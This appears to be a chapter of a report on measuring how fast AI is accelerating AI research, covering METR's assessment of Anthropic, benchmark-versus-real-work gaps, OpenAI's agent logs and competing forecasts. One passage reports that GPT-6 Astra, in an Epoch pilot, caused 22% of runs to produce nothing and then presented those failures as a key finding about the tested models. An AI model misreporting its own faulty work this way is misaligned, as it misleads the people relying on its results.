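### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most consequential use of an index so far has been inside Anthropic. In its August 2026 risk report, the company acknowledged that its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate. Benzinga (2026) reported that this had made Anthropic less confident in its view that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up that research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice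 as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use the company's models for free.

METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The published evidence is mainly Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). If every point on the index represented the same amount of progress, the past year would contain nearly two years of progress at the earlier pace.

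That interval understates the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the acceleration is measurement error, but if other companies tune their models more heavily to benchmarks, the figure for all developers is the less trustworthy one.

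The cause is even less certain. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. Lorica adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. AP (2026) reported, without that qualification, that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

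Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at public models could still conclude that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, but outside researchers can't access those models to repeat the tests.

Outsiders can't examine most of the remaining evidence either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it removed confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. This is a serious reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the problem worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders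 can't judge how much of the material had to stay secret.

The agreement let METR state its main conclusions freely and disclose which of them depended on redacted material. This is better than a company's unsupported word, but other experts must still trust METR's interpretation of evidence they have not seen. Even with full access, those experts might have disagreed. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

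Anthropic's risk report shows how much can depend on access to the private version. The public version said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models in July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

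The 2025 call for better measurement started from the premise that society needs an expert consensus based on evidence. On this question, the experts who had seen the most evidence could publish their conclusions but not most of their reasons. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give lawmakers the evidence, but outside researchers could check it only if Congress made it public.

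## Whether test scores match performance on real work

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, yet it does professional-quality work on only about 21% of the paid freelance projects in a benchmark called the Remote Labor Index. Anthropic's researchers described this kind of gap in 2025, when they wrote that real-world impact often lags behind scores. An agent's work may pass an automatic check and still be unacceptable to the person who asked for it. Even acceptable work may not make anyone more productive, if explaining the task and checking the result take as long as doing the task without the agent. A flawed draft, however, saves time when it is quick to fix.

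### Code that passes its tests

In August 2025 METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an agent on 18 real tasks from large open-source software projects. METR scored the code automatically, using tests written by the projects' maintainers, and also had a person review the work as a whole. The code passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was fit to merge as it stood. Common faults were missing tests, thin documentation and poor formatting.

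The drop from 38% to zero makes the agent look less useful than it was. METR estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix a solution that passed the tests, about a third of the time needed for the whole task. Saving two-thirds of the work on 38% of the tasks comes to about a quarter of the work overall, before subtracting the time spent reviewing the failures.

METR now cites the lower holistic scores as one reason an eight-hour time horizon wouldn't let AI automate all jobs. Another is its earlier finding that agents do worse on messier tasks. The 2025 comparison was small and used a model that is now old, but METR also concluded in a March 2026 note that maintainers would reject many of the solutions that pass SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of software repairs.

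### Work that a client or employer would accept

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. An agent's score is the share of projects on which reviewers judge its work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at launch scored 2.5%. Low quality was the most common fault, followed by incomplete or malformed files. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a score of 41.3% for the new model and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

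The scores support the impact premise, since models that have nearly saturated the hardest exams still fail most of these projects. But the lag can shrink quickly. Scores on the projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, which is about as fast as progress on *Humanity's Last Exam*, where the best score took around a year and a half to rise from a low level to 55.5%. A benchmark of paid work may therefore saturate about as soon as an academic one.

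Epoch AI has tried a test closer to real employment by giving models its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch graded the results against a rubric listing what it would expect a human employee to get right. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

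The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this does not put the models two-thirds of the way to doing the job, because they may have met mostly the easier items. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to copy, but its chart was too cluttered for readers to see the point.

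Newer models have not changed this result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's own capability index.

The choice of tasks partly explains this result. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing tasks that models can do keeps the test useful for finding weaknesses, but it also means that "none met the standard" applies only to the remaining tasks, at one small research organisation.

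Fable 5.2 matches professionals on two-fifths of freelance projects but meets the standard on none of Epoch's tasks. One likely reason is that a client can hand a freelance project to a stranger with a written brief, whereas Epoch's tasks depend on house style and a sense of what the organisation finds interesting. METR's contractors had a similar disadvantage compared with the maintainers of the software they were fixing.

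Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, found the same weakness when he tried Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking it to recreate a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He thinks the finished website would have taken people months, and he found no major errors in it. But the first version was accurate and joyless, and the second was a children's game. The model fixed each problem in minutes but didn't identify any of them itself. Mollick isn't sure whether the model's taste or his own instructions were at fault. The result of any test of acceptable work depends partly on how well someone explained what they wanted.

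### Whether AI makes people faster

METR ran a randomised trial in 2025 to measure productivity directly. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

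The 19% figure describes the tools of early 2025 and doesn't show how current ones affect developers' speed. METR wrote in its report for the winter of 2025–26 that newer models speed developers up materially. The developers' misjudgement is still relevant because much of the evidence about productivity since then is based on people's impressions.

METR also found that it could no longer run the trial reliably. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up the work and didn't want to do it without AI. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. If the developer withholds the first five, the trial will show no speed-up, although AI would have saved a quarter of the total time. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its raw data suggested.

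Many developers had also begun running several agents at once. Someone who supervises three agents for two hours and finishes three tasks may record two hours for each, although each took only 40 minutes of that person's time. METR described these problems in February 2026 and said it was changing the study design and exploring alternatives, such as automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

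### OpenAI's record of delegated tasks

OpenAI has studied the work its researchers already give to agents, an approach that doesn't require anyone to stop using AI. The first of two reports, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at each task and to estimate how long a person would have taken. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates had generally risen since January, but people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

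OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, followed on 18 November with an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate of success without human intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

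Success also varied greatly with the kind of work, which a single average would not show. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing code to run finished models and serve them to users.

Better models may not explain all of the increase since March, because researchers also learn which tasks to delegate. Suppose agents' success rates stay fixed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on coding tasks. If monitoring makes up a fifth of the delegated work and coding the rest, the overall success rate is 36%. If monitoring grows to three-fifths, the overall rate rises to 57% even though the agents have not improved. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that stronger models and better choices about delegation could both explain the actual increase, and OpenAI cautioned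 that its figures do not isolate changes in capability.

The figures could also understate how much the agents improved, if the tasks within each time range became harder. In September OpenAI reported that its researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks. Either way, the figures cover only the work that researchers chose to delegate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) omits this qualification when it reports that agents complete 46% of multi-hour research jobs.

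Choosing tasks by how well they suit AI distorts METR's trial and OpenAI's logs in different ways. Developers kept the tasks best suited to AI out of the trial, so its results understated AI's benefit. If OpenAI's researchers give agents that kind of task, the success rate in the logs is higher than agents would achieve across all of the company's research.

Success rates don't show how much faster the research goes. The other figures from November mostly measure activity or opinion. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, but The Rundown AI notes that this is little evidence of the quality of their output. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep access to the best agents for three months. But METR's developers also valued their tools highly while the tools were slowing them down. In interviews,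 OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop", though they credited the company's coding agent, Codex, with helping to produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Naam's case against the charts

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer known for early predictions about solar power, has used OpenAI's figures to attack forecasts based on METR's chart. He was already sceptical. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, had questioned whether AI that improves itself would lead to runaway progress. His November essay rests on a comparison of time horizons at 80% reliability:

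1. Forecasters estimate the horizons of recent models by converting their scores on Epoch's capability index into METR's hours.
2. OpenAI's and Google's data on their own agents show how long a task can be before success falls below 80% in real work.
3. For the same models, the converted horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.
4. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts predicted, so the gap is widening.

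Naam concludes that the charts mislead people about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. He also gives a larger ratio of 133 between an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September and OpenAI's internal horizon. Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at about 12 minutes.

METR's formula gives a rough check, because two success rates are enough to determine its curve. Treating the two time ranges as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, gives these results:

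| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon if a fifth of the tasks are impossible | 19 minutes | 44 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's, so his starting point looks sound. But his claim about slow growth depends heavily on the 80% threshold. Over seven months, the implied 80% horizon barely changed, while the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. That is just outside the range of 2.1 to 4.9 months in METR's November update. With only two points per curve and a changing mix of tasks, this is weak evidence for any exact rate, but it doesn't show that progress in real work has stalled.

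#### Replies to Naam

A large gap remains even without using the index to estimate hours, which some critics object to. METR found in its update that the best models can finish tasks that take about a working week, roughly 18 times the 2.2 hours that OpenAI's figures imply at 50% reliability.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic's models are far ahead of OpenAI's. That could explain part of the 133-fold ratio, but not the 33-fold one, which is a like-for-like comparison.

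The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Real requests can be contradictory, lack a necessary permission or rest on an idea that doesn't work, whereas METR tries to remove faulty tasks from its suite. If nobody could complete a fifth of the tasks in OpenAI's data, the best possible success rate would be 80%, and no model could have an 80% horizon. Leaving those tasks out, as in the table's last row, raises the October horizon from 16 to 44 minutes. That accounts for less than a threefold difference in level, but it affects growth more, because the 80% horizon would then have more than doubled since March.

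More of the gap could be explained by whose working time each estimate uses. METR's hours are those of a skilled newcomer. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the code, the same task would look 5 to 18 times shorter, based on METR's comparison of contractors with maintainers. Combined with the effect of the impossible tasks, the gap would be 13-fold to 48-fold, a range that includes Naam's 33. Both inputs are rough, so this shows only that the two sets of figures may be compatible. It also supports Naam's practical point, since anyone who reads METR's hours as hours of an employee's work will expect far too much of AI.

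METR's results on its more expensive tasks are also closer to OpenAI's experience. In the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, results were weaker on expert-graded work, which fits OpenAI researchers' complaints about their agents' judgment. Naam credits METR with recognising the problem and working on it.

### Forecasts that moved the other way

While Naam was arguing that the forecasts were far too fast, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts earlier in an update published on 10 November. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the person with the earliest forecast put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually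 all tasks before 2028.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) presents the update as one of several reactions to METR's assessment of Anthropic. The forecasters' main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research. They published eight days before OpenAI released its November figures, so they couldn't have used them. Naam makes little use of data from Anthropic because the company has released much less detail than OpenAI.

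The AI Futures Project and Naam reach different conclusions, but their evidence can be compatible. A lab may work much faster with agents that fail at half of their longer tasks, if failures are easy to spot and researchers can run several attempts at once. Whether AI could then replace the best researchers depends on whether it can do the work people still do, including choosing what to try and noticing when a result is wrong. The AI Futures Project expects AI to take over that work soon, while Naam expects much slower progress because agents at OpenAI and Google are unreliable. Naam wants Anthropic to publish figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and OpenAI has proposed that all AI labs publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up their research.
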